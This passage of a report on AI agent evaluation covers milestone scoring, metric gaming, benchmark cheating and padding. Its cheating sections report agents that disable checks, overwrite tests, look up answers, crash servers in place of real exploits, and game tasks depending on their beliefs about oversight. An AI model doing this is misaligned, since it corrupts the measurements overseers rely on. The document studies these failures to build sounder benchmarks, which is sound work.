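Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much difference this makes. They give an agent a budget of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone and not a run through the whole task. If all k milestones have the same success probability p, the chance of completing the task within the budget is approximately

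failure erases all progress: B × pᵏ

failure erases nothing: (Bp)ᵏ / k!

In the first case, the agent needs k successes in a row, and there are about B places where such a run could start. In the second, it needs any k successes among its B attempts, and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed.

With four milestones, a success rate of 0.01 and a budget of 10, the formulas give a chance of 1 in 10 million if failure erases all progress and about 42 in 10 million if it erases nothing. Both formulas are approximations for large budgets and small values of Bp. Because a budget of 10 is not large, the exact chances are lower, at about 0.7 and 20 in 10 million, and differ by a factor of 29. The gap widens quickly as the budget grows. With 100 attempts, the exact chance is about one in a million if failure erases all progress and 1.8% if it erases nothing.

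#### How many failures a safety claim needs

The evaluator doesn't know p and has only test results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "clean sheet" for a record in which every attempt at every milestone failed. They ask how many failures it must contain to support a claim such as "within 100 attempts, this agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task". For a four-milestone task and 97.5% confidence, their method requires nine failures at each milestone if a failure erases all progress, and 111 at each if the agent keeps its progress.

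The total number of failures the evaluator needs grows roughly with the fourth root of the attempt budget if failures erase progress, and in direct proportion to the budget if they don't. For a budget of a million attempts and a maximum risk of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failures in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

They also apply the method to real results from DeepMind's 2024 evaluations. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Each model's 40 failures support claiming a risk of at most 1% for up to 185 milestone attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

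The same record covers 166 independent, complete runs through the task. An evaluator who tested only complete runs would need about 61,000 failures in a row to support the same claim. Almost all of the saving from using 40 short tests instead comes from two assumptions that the tests can't confirm. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and at every point in a real attempt, its chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than in the test.

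The second condition fails if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose a task has two milestones, and in 10% of campaigns the agent happens on an approach that works at both, while in the rest it fails at both. An evaluator who starts afresh for each test measures 10% at each milestone and multiplies the two to get 1%, a tenth of the agent's actual completion rate. Correlation between criteria also makes a graded score noisier.

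### A 32-step network attack

In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, evaluators could follow partial progress on a dangerous task until a model finished it. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reports the number of steps completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores those, so one attempt can have two different progress scores.

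In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

What had that average of 16 predicted about finishing? By itself, very little. Here are some assumptions that all produce an average of 16 steps, with the completion rate each implies:

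| How attempts go | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Every attempt gets stuck after step 16 | 0% |
| The agent has an independent 50% chance at each step, whatever happened before | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| The agent passes each step with probability 0.953 and stops at its first failure | 22% |
| Half the attempts finish and half fail at step 1 | 50% |

The third assumption is probably the most natural for an attack in which each step makes the next one possible. It predicts about two completions in ten attempts for Opus 4.6, which had none, and between four and five for Mythos Preview, which had three. Ten attempts per model are too few to reject the assumption, but both results are lower than it predicts.

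The averages also don't show that most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 came from its three completed attempts. Those attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. Stretches of hard steps in the second half, followed by easier ones, would produce this pattern, but the averages can't show where each attempt stopped.

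The average was still useful as a warning, because pass-fail scoring would not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that couldn't take the first step. But the average didn't show when a model would finish, and AISI's pass-fail measurements were no better at predicting the speed of progress. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

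GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps, according to a chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It too finished in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview was finishing in six of ten by May.

#### Steps that the agent never reaches

When an attempt stops early, the score provides no evidence about the later steps. In AISI's April testing, Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. A month later, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Starting the agent past the obstacle, as the milestone method does, would have tested its industrial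 skills directly.

Evaluators can estimate full success from partial progress only if they know the route in advance. AISI's next test, Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

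The models had help that real attackers might not get. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. If AISI had made taking over one of those machines the first milestone, an attempt could have missed it and still completed the attack. The milestone method leaves out such successes.

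### When a milestone is not progress

A milestone score also goes wrong in the opposite direction, when an agent reaches milestones without getting closer to finishing. *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the data to examine this. It built 813 tasks in the video game Minecraft. Each task requires an agent to complete one to four subgoals, some of which the instructions leave out. A program checks each milestone by a simple rule, such as whether the agent holds a certain item or has entered a certain area.

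To test whether the milestones measured real progress, the researchers asked people to watch Claude Opus 4.6 play and rate how well it did on a five-point scale. The average rating rose with the number of milestones reached, from below 3 for none to nearly 4 for all of them. The researchers conclude that milestones are a reliable stand-in for human judgement. This is decent evidence that the milestones track something people recognise as progress, but it covers only one model, and a difference of little more than a point between reaching none and reaching all isn't very large. Agreement with human ratings also doesn't show that partial progress predicts completion.

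The benchmark's main results are more informative on that point. For Opus 4.6, the average share of milestones reached hardly changes as tasks get longer, while the completion rate falls by more than half:

| Subgoals in the task | Milestones reached | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 33% |
| 3 | 55% | 21% |
| 4 | 53% | 12% |

Raising the milestone rate to the power of the number of subgoals gives 32%, 17% and 8%, which are fair approximations here. If the agent instead had the same chance at each subgoal and stopped at its first failure, an average of 53% on the four-subgoal tasks would imply a completion rate of 34%, almost three times the true figure. The best way to estimate a completion rate from partial progress can therefore vary between sets of tasks, and evaluators need some completed attempts to find out which method works.

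Milestone scores can also rank models differently from completion rates. On tasks with more than one subgoal, GPT-5.4 reached more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43% against 41%) but completed fewer of the 553 tasks (42, or 7.6%, against 54, or 9.8%). The difference in completions is small enough to be due to chance, but an evaluator would still have had no good reason to expect GPT-5.4 to finish more often.

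For a milestone that every successful attempt must pass, there is a simple measure of how much reaching it matters:

P(success | reached) = P(success) / P(reached)

If half of all attempts reach a milestone that success requires, reaching it doubles the chance of success. If 99% do, reaching it raises the chance by only about 1%, and a score that gives the milestone a full share of the points mostly rewards agents for a step that almost every attempt completes. With ten easy milestones before one very hard one, all weighted equally, nearly every system would score 10/11, or 91%, however far it was from finishing.

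Reaching a milestone that isn't necessary for the task may not make success more likely. An agent could wander into the right area of a Minecraft world by accident, or collect an item by a method that uses up what it needs later. Evaluators can check for this by comparing completion rates between attempts that reached the milestone and attempts that didn't. If no attempt has succeeded, they can make the comparison with a stronger system, with human experts or on an easier version of the task, although success in those cases may depend on different milestones.

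## When a metric can be raised without more capability

An agent that wanders into the right area of a Minecraft world earns points by accident. A metric is malleable if a simple trick can reliably earn such points.

### A definition

The definition starts from a set of cheap changes to an output, such as adding text, repeating part of the answer, listing alternatives or submitting nothing at all. A change is cheap if someone who lacks the ability that the test measures could still make it. Write y for an output, s(y) for its score and t(y) for the output after change t. A metric resists a set of changes T if, for every change t in T and every system,

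average of s(t(y)) − average of s(y) ≤ ε

where the averages run over all the tasks and ε is a small amount that the evaluator fixes in advance. If any change in T raises some system's average by more than ε, the metric is malleable with respect to T.

Whether a metric resists gaming depends on which tricks are considered. In the planted-errors task, suppose a program has 200 lines, ten of which contain errors, and a system lists six of those ten and nothing else. If it adds 50 of the other lines at random, it will catch about one of the four errors it missed, raising its recall from 0.6 to about 0.7. Its precision will fall from 1 to about 0.13, so precision doesn't reward this trick. But a system whose list contains both right and wrong entries can usually raise its precision by deleting every entry except the one it is surest of.

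Whether F1 resists added lines also depends on ε. A system that finds nothing can list all 200 lines and get an F1 of 20/210, or about 0.095. F1 is therefore resistant if ε is 0.1 but not if ε is 0.05.

Replacing an imperfect output with a perfect answer would raise the score on any metric. That change takes more capability, so it doesn't belong among the changes used to test whether a metric can be gamed.

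The term "malleable" comes from cryptography, where it describes an encryption scheme that lets an attacker turn one encrypted message into another with related contents, without being able to read either. An attacker who guessed the format of an encrypted bank transfer could increase the amount this way. Dolev, Dwork and Naor (1991), in *Non-malleable cryptography*, studied schemes that prevent this. As with metrics, resistance depends on which changes are allowed. Encyclopedia.pub notes that non-malleable codes, which protect data against tampering, can't exist if the attacker may tamper in any way, but do exist for many broad families of tampering.

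"Malleable" has no settled use in AI evaluation. Evaluators more often write about reward hacking, task gaming or cheating, which are broader terms.

CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web software with known vulnerabilities, is a clear example. In one kind of attack, the agent uses a SLEEP command to make a database pause and infers the database's contents from the delays. The grader only checked whether a SLEEP command appeared in the database's log, not whether it had run. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, and that this inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. The benchmark's developers have since released *CVE-Bench v2.0*, with fixes meant to stop agents from taking shortcuts.

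#### The same trick under both kinds of score

CVE-Bench is a pass-fail test. Whether pass-fail scoring reduces malleability depends on how good the system already is. Suppose a task has ten independent criteria, a system meets each with probability p, and a trick satisfies one of them for free. The average score rises by

proportional: (1 − p) / 10

pass-fail: (1 − p) × p⁹

because under pass-fail scoring the trick only helps attempts that miss this criterion and meet the other nine. At p = 0.5, the trick adds 5 percentage points to the graded score and 0.1 to the pass-fail score. At p = 0.9, it adds 1 point to the graded score and 3.9 to the pass-fail score. The gains are equal when p is about 0.77. Pass-fail scoring therefore gives good protection on hard tasks, but a system that is already close to full marks can gain more from a trick than it would under graded scoring.

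Evaluators can test whether a metric can be raised without more capability by making easy changes to saved outputs and grading them again. They should try combinations as well as single changes. If an output fails two criteria, a trick that fixes only one leaves its pass-fail score at 0, but using a trick for each raises it to 1.

Testing many changes will also produce false positives if the grader is noisy. If 20 changes have no real effect and the evaluator measures each with an independent standard error of 2 percentage points, the largest apparent gain will average almost 4 points. A change that seems to work needs a second test on fresh tasks.

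### Leaks, tampering and the wrong skill

A score can overstate ability for reasons other than malleability, and these need different remedies.

If the answers leak, a system can submit a correct output without working it out. Because the output is correct, a better scoring rule wouldn't help, and the evaluator has to close the leak. *Background*, a page about earlier cases from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

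Tampering means changing the grader or the files it relies on, and the remedy is to deny the agent access to them. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the files in it without the password. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by replacing the tests with one that always passes. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how agents doing machine-learning work compromise their own evaluation.

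A test can also measure the wrong skill, even if its score can't be raised without more capability. If all ten planted errors were misspelt variable names, a high score would take real ability, but it would be little evidence of whether the system could find security flaws. The test would need different tasks to measure that.

### Cheating on pass-fail tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the records of its own agent evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman published the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* in November 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement less valid. The definition doesn't require the model to break a stated rule or have any awareness of wrongdoing.

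The three benchmarks in the table are all pass-fail tests. The last column gives the share of all attempts that succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark | What models did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (find a secret string by hacking) | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repair real software) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repair real software) | Disabled a check so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
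| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

The first two rows are examples of leaks, and the last two are examples of malleability. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent had to write a request that exploited a particular vulnerability to send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped, so an agent that knew nothing about the vulnerability could pass.

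All four rates are lower bounds. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models review each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported only detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked the successful cases.

Pooling the models also hides differences between them. In CAISI's SWE-bench data, all five cases of passing the tests without a real repair came from one of the five models, o4-mini. It attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was 1%. A difference of one percentage point could change the ranking of two closely matched models. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so fixing those tasks would probably remove much of the problem.

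#### Tricks that failed

On Cybench, all 14 models that CAISI checked tried to cheat on at least one task by guessing the secret string, but none ever guessed correctly. Under pass-fail scoring, even a nearly correct guess earned nothing. A grader that gave partial credit for matching characters would have rewarded some of the guesses, because these strings often begin in a known format.

On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the test files. This also failed, because the scoring system restores the files before grading.

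The remedies in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* match the causes of cheating fairly closely. To prevent leaks, CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in security tests to installing packages and visiting approved sites. To counter code written to fit known tests, it suggests adding tests that the agent can't see. Under its new CVE-Bench instructions, crashing the server without using the vulnerability counts as a failure. Evaluators have to enforce a rule like that, or models that ignore it will outscore models that follow it.

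#### Newer models

Most of the models CAISI studied are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined attempts by models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview to find secret strings. Every model tried to cheat in some of its attempts. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

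That figure isn't comparable with CAISI's rates. AISI counted attempts to cheat whether or not they worked, and it defined cheating more narrowly, as going outside the task's scope or breaking a rule. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. AISI found no correlation between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods matter more. CAISI's background page describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, so the models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Models may behave differently when they cannot pass honestly, which could explain part of the disagreement.

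### Where gaming comes from

A developer can tune a system for a score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) says that companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. This spending shows how much a good score can be worth, though buying more computing isn't gaming in itself. Telling the model to list every line that might contain an error costs almost nothing by comparison, and developers can try many such instructions and keep whichever scores best.

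Training, including training against a rubric, can also lead a model to game a metric. The model may keep a habit that training rewarded even when a test uses different scoring rules, and the habit could then raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

A model can also work out the scoring rule during the test, from the instructions or from files it can read. *Why do models task game* studied actions that seem to complete a task but don't, and found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro takes them depends on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability. A fixed habit from training wouldn't vary with those beliefs, although training may have taught the model to pay attention to graders.

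Hiding the rubric makes it harder for a model to work out the scoring rule during the test, but it does little about a developer who already knows the benchmark or a habit the model acquired earlier. Because developers can search for the trick that raises the score most, evaluators who expect tuning should test a wide range of changes.

It can be hard to tell why a model gamed a test. When o4-mini disabled a check in the code it was supposed to repair, it might have been repeating something that training had rewarded, or it might have reasoned that the tests would then pass. CAISI leaves such questions aside because the score is wrong either way. But a developer who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know the cause, because changing the training would help more if training had rewarded the behaviour.

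### Testing a system that does nothing

The simplest way to test whether a metric can be raised without more capability is to measure the trivial baseline, the score of a system that does nothing, guesses at random or always gives the same answer. This could mean submitting one fixed string of answers to a multiple-choice exam, or a patch that changes nothing to a coding test. The test takes little effort because it doesn't require running a model.

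Any system that scores below the baseline can discard its output and submit the trivial one instead, which raises its score without any gain in capability.

An agent could raise its score without being more capable on τ-bench, a pass-fail benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one and, on some tasks, checks whether the agent's reply contains certain text. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it can pass such tasks.

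Zhu and colleagues tested two trivial agents. One did nothing, and the other printed all the data so that its reply would contain any text the grader checked for.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Shop tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. It would have gained three percentage points by doing nothing.

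The trivial agents behave the same way every time, so repeating the test doesn't lower their scores. The do-nothing agent's pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for any k, while an ordinary agent's pass^k falls as k grows. Using a larger k to measure reliability more strictly therefore improves the do-nothing agent's score relative to an ordinary agent's.

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, had a similar flaw. Its language-model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A". WebArena's flaws together inflated scores by up to 5.2 percentage points, so this one mattered much less than the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks.

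Constant answers can also score well on tasks that have no fixed answer. In 2024, researchers got high marks from language-model judges by giving the same irrelevant reply to every question.

#### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. It covers benchmarks in which a system completes tasks in several steps. Several items address the tricks in this section, such as passing by guessing or by listing every possible answer. Another item is whether the benchmark's developers report the results of a trivial agent.

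The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Nine reported no results for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, which passed only because the researchers accepted its search-engine results as a trivial baseline. Seven of the ten failed on task validity, the requirement that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Seven also failed on outcome validity, the requirement that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

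Task validity and outcome validity are hard to separate in practice. Zhu and colleagues present τ-bench as an example of poor task validity because an agent can pass without knowing the airline's rules, but in their detailed assessment it satisfies every item on task validity and fails four on outcome validity. They assessed the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and later versions may have fixed some of the flaws.

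#### Choosing the baseline

An evaluator should try several trivial systems and use the highest score as the baseline. In the planted-errors task, an empty list has a recall of 0, but a list of every line has a recall of 1. Precision is undefined for an empty list because the formula gives 0/0. An evaluator who sets it to 1 because the list contains no wrong entries would give a perfect precision score to a system that does nothing.

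Unbalanced answers also raise the baseline. If 90% of the programs in a test contain no errors, a system that always answers "no errors" will be right 90% of the time.

### Subtracting the baseline

Evaluators can rescale a score so that the trivial baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. For a score s and a baseline b below 1,

corrected score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Suppose a system can do a share a of the tasks and scores b, the same as the trivial baseline, on the rest. Its overall score is then s = a + (1 − a)b, so a = (s − b)/(1 − b). On a test with four options per question, guessing gives b = 0.25, so a score of 0.70 becomes 0.45/0.75 = 0.6.

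On τ-bench's airline tasks, the higher of the two trivial scores gives b = 0.40. A score of 0.70 becomes 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, and the GPT-4o agent's 0.35 becomes −0.08. The negative score means that the agent did worse than one with no ability.

But the justification doesn't fit τ-bench well, because the trivial successes aren't spread evenly over the tasks. Suppose that 38 of 100 tasks are impossible, as in the airline set. One agent could score 0.70 by refusing all 38 and completing 32 of the other 62. Another could get the same score by completing all 62 and refusing only eight of the impossible tasks. Both have a corrected score of 0.5, although the second agent completes almost twice as many of the possible tasks. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show the difference.

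The correction also doesn't remove the incentive to game. It is a straight-line rescaling, so it never changes the order of two systems on the same test, and anything that raises the original score also raises the corrected one. A trick that adds g to the original score adds

g / (1 − b)

to the corrected score. With b = 0.40, a gain of three percentage points becomes a gain of five. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't make real differences any easier to detect either.

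An airline agent that can't handle a request can leave the database unchanged without lowering its score, and it passes if the request turns out to be impossible. To remove that incentive, the evaluator has to change the grading, for example by requiring the agent to identify the rule that forbids a requested refund.

A baseline of 0 doesn't prove that a metric resists gaming. CVE-Bench had a loophole that let agents pass some attacks by getting a SLEEP command into a database's log, but an agent that sent no queries would still have failed them. Similarly, an empty list of errors has a recall of 0, but adding random lines to a decent list can raise its recall. A trivial baseline only measures what a system can score without a real answer, so evaluators also need to test how much it can gain by padding a real one.

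## Padding an answer to collect credit

Padding means adding material to an answer to match more of what earns points. It works on any score that only rewards what an answer contains, because the additions can't lower the score. Recall, for example, can rise but not fall as a list gets longer. The same is true of a rubric score if points are given only for including things.

Suppose one attempt at the planted-errors task, again in a 200-line program, lists six of the ten errors and nothing else, while another lists 100 suspect lines, including all ten errors. The longer list scores higher on recall, 1.0 to 0.6, although 90 of its 100 entries are wrong. It scores lower on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with 0.18 to the shorter list's 0.75.

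### Deriving F1

An ordinary average of precision and recall would not do. It would give the long list 0.55, and a list of all 200 lines would still get 0.525 for no work at all. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Write h for the correct entries submitted, n for all entries submitted and g for the correct entries that exist. Precision is then h/n, recall is h/g, and the harmonic mean is the reciprocal of their average reciprocal:

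1/F1 = ½ × (n/h + g/h)

F1 = 2h / (n + g)

Every extra entry adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction, and a correct one also adds 2 to the top. If an extra entry has probability q of being correct, it raises the expected F1 when

q > h / (n + g) = F1 / 2

It is therefore worth adding a line to the short list only if that line is more than 37.5% likely to be an error. For a system with an F1 of 0.2, a 10% chance is enough, so F1 discourages padding much more in good systems than in poor ones.

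Evaluators can shift the balance with a weight β:

F_β = (1 + β²)h / (n + β²g)

A missed entry now counts as much as β² wrong ones, and an extra entry pays when q > F_β / (1 + β²).

| β | Short list | Long list | Chance of being correct at which an extra entry pays for the short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 4% |

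The long list scores higher than the short one when β is above about 3.7. Adding lines at random still wouldn't raise the short list's score at β = 4, since only about 2% of the lines it left out contain errors, but adding mildly suspicious lines would. An evaluator who thinks missing a flaw is as bad as checking four false alarms should set β to 2.

### BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers in translation and summarisation ran into the same problem more than 20 years ago. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, scores a machine translation by precision, the share of its words and short phrases that also appear in human translations. Precision alone favours very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies it by a brevity penalty. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, and c is smaller than r, the penalty is

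exp(1 − r/c)

BLEU cuts a translation's score by 63% if it is half as long as the reference. It also limits how often a repeated word can earn credit. But a translation of the right length could still drop a "not" or put matching phrases in the wrong order and lose little of its score.

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, scores a summary mainly by recall, the share of a reference summary's words and phrases that also appear in the summary being scored, so copying out the whole document would score very well. Summarisation contests at the time capped summary length, and researchers working without a cap often reported an F1 version instead, which also penalises extra words.

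### Adding a precision term

Several recent benchmarks for systems that search the web or the scientific literature score precision as well as recall. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions, most of which require an exhaustive list, and ranks systems by F1. It also reports how many answers contain every correct item plus some wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research found every correct item on 56% of the questions, but about a fifth of those answers also included wrong items.

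The ranking of two other models, GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) and Gemini 3 Pro, depends on the measure. Both listed every correct item on about 66% of the questions, so they tie if extra items aren't penalized. If an answer must contain every correct item and nothing else, GPT-5 leads by 59.4% to 56.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Gemini leads on F1, by 76.9 to 73.2, largely because it was less often completely wrong.

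*PatentAgentBench* (2026) uses F1 to score comparisons of patent features, but when an agent searches for earlier patents that could invalidate a new one, it uses recall over everything the agent returns. Missing a decisive patent is a serious error, so this may be reasonable, but the score gives an agent no reason to stop adding patents.

A precision term wrongly counts genuine finds as mistakes when the reference list is incomplete, as *PROBE*'s list of bugs is. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) avoids using one for questions such as which dishes use a certain ingredient. If the reference has seven dishes, one important check requires the answer to name at least two of them, and a less important check for each dish gives credit for naming more. Dishes outside the seven don't affect the score. An answer therefore isn't penalized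 for including a correct eighth dish, but it can also list 50 dishes without losing credit.

Precision, measured as the share of claims that are true, can also reward padding. An answer with five true claims out of ten has a precision of 0.5. Adding 40 well-known facts raises it to 0.9.

### Limiting length

Another remedy is to stop counting after a certain number of entries. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, accepts at most 16 selections. One of its scores counts only the first n, where n is the number of correct entries for that question. Under this rule, only the first ten entries of the long list would count. If the list were in random order, those ten would include one error on average, for a score of 0.1. If the system had first listed the entries it considered most likely to be errors, it could deservedly score much higher.

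This requires the evaluator to know n. *AstaBench* (2025) has to estimate it for literature searches where nobody has a full list of the relevant papers. A fixed limit is simpler but less precise. *T-Search* (2026) counts only ten retrieved items, and where it scores whole documents, it gives credit only once for several passages from the same document. With a limit of ten, a system can add seven guesses without penalty when a question has three relevant documents, and its recall can't exceed 0.5 when there are 20.

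For written reports, the limit has to be on words or claims. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) grades long reports by deep research agents, which search many sources before they write. Each of the 144 research questions has about 300 criteria, and a report meets a criterion by covering a particular relationship documented in Wikipedia. Irrelevant material does not lower the score.

Among seven models that used the same search tools, those that wrote longer reports on average almost always scored higher. But among systems with their own web search, Grok 4.5 scored higher with about 1,700 words (51.0) than Perplexity Sonar Deep Research did with about 9,000 (46.1). The researchers then reran the seven models on 24 of the questions, with instructions to aim for 1,200 words.

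| Model | Words, no target | Score | Words, target of 1,200 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 49.1 | 1,198 | 43.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 45.2 | 1,496 | 44.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 45.1 | 1,350 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 43.2 | 1,225 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 36.9 | 1,239 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 35.8 | 1,163 | 33.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 32.1 | 1,035 | 34.0 |

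The gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 17 points to 11, and two pairs of models changed places. GLM 5.2 took first place from Qwen3.8 Max, but it exceeded the length target by 25% while Qwen3.8 Max kept to it. When a length limit isn't enforced, models that exceed it have an advantage. Small score changes may also be noise, since DeepSeek V4 Pro gained a point while writing slightly less.

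A strict length limit changes what the test measures because, as Huang and colleagues point out, systems must also compress their findings and choose between them. The best systems may still rank highest. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a test of research planning, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini still scored highest when the instructions limited length, while GPT-4.1 and o4-mini improved when allowed to write more.

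### Negative criteria

A rubric can also deduct points for unwanted content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a model whose answers nearly tripled in length during training against a rubric. It found that longer answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, but that length had almost no relationship with meeting the criteria that reward leaving something out.

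Padding is hard to penalize because someone has to foresee what it will look like. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,520 negative criteria for grading financial research reports. Each describes a poor substitute for the required analysis, such as quoting industry averages instead of comparing a firm with named competitors. Two language-model graders applied the criteria about 25,000 times and found violations in only 1.0% and 0.6% of cases. Either the reports rarely had these faults or the graders missed them. The two graders agreed only modestly on which cases were violations (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

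Subtracting points for false statements can change a ranking. In Chen and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL 235B met 39.4% of the checks and GPT-5.4 met 39.5%, but Qwen scored 33.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 42.6, mainly because Qwen contradicted the reference about twice as often. The rule still doesn't penalize padding that is true but useless.

### Correcting for length

Evaluators can estimate how much length affects the score and subtract that effect, instead of restricting length. Dubois and colleagues did this in 2024 with a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between a system's answer and a baseline answer. The model tended to choose the longer one. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the choice from the system, the question and the difference in length, then used it to calculate how often the system would win if the lengths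 were equal. Before the correction, one system's win rate ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or verbose, and afterward it ranged from 42% to 52%.

The correction removed only the advantage of length. The fixed, irrelevant reply that language-model judges rated highly later that year still reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of medical answers, now uses a simpler correction. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for an answer of ℓ characters with an unadjusted score s:

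adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2000)

With c = 0.0000294, every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 2.9 points out of 100. The report also applies the formula to another test, HealthBench Hard, with c more than twice as large. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.2. Their answers average about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, which implies unadjusted scores of about 41.7 and 38.9. The adjustment turns KMed-31B's lead of about three points into a deficit of 16. KMed-31B would have lost its lead even with c at less than half the value HealthBench Professional uses, so the reversal doesn't depend on the harsher penalty.

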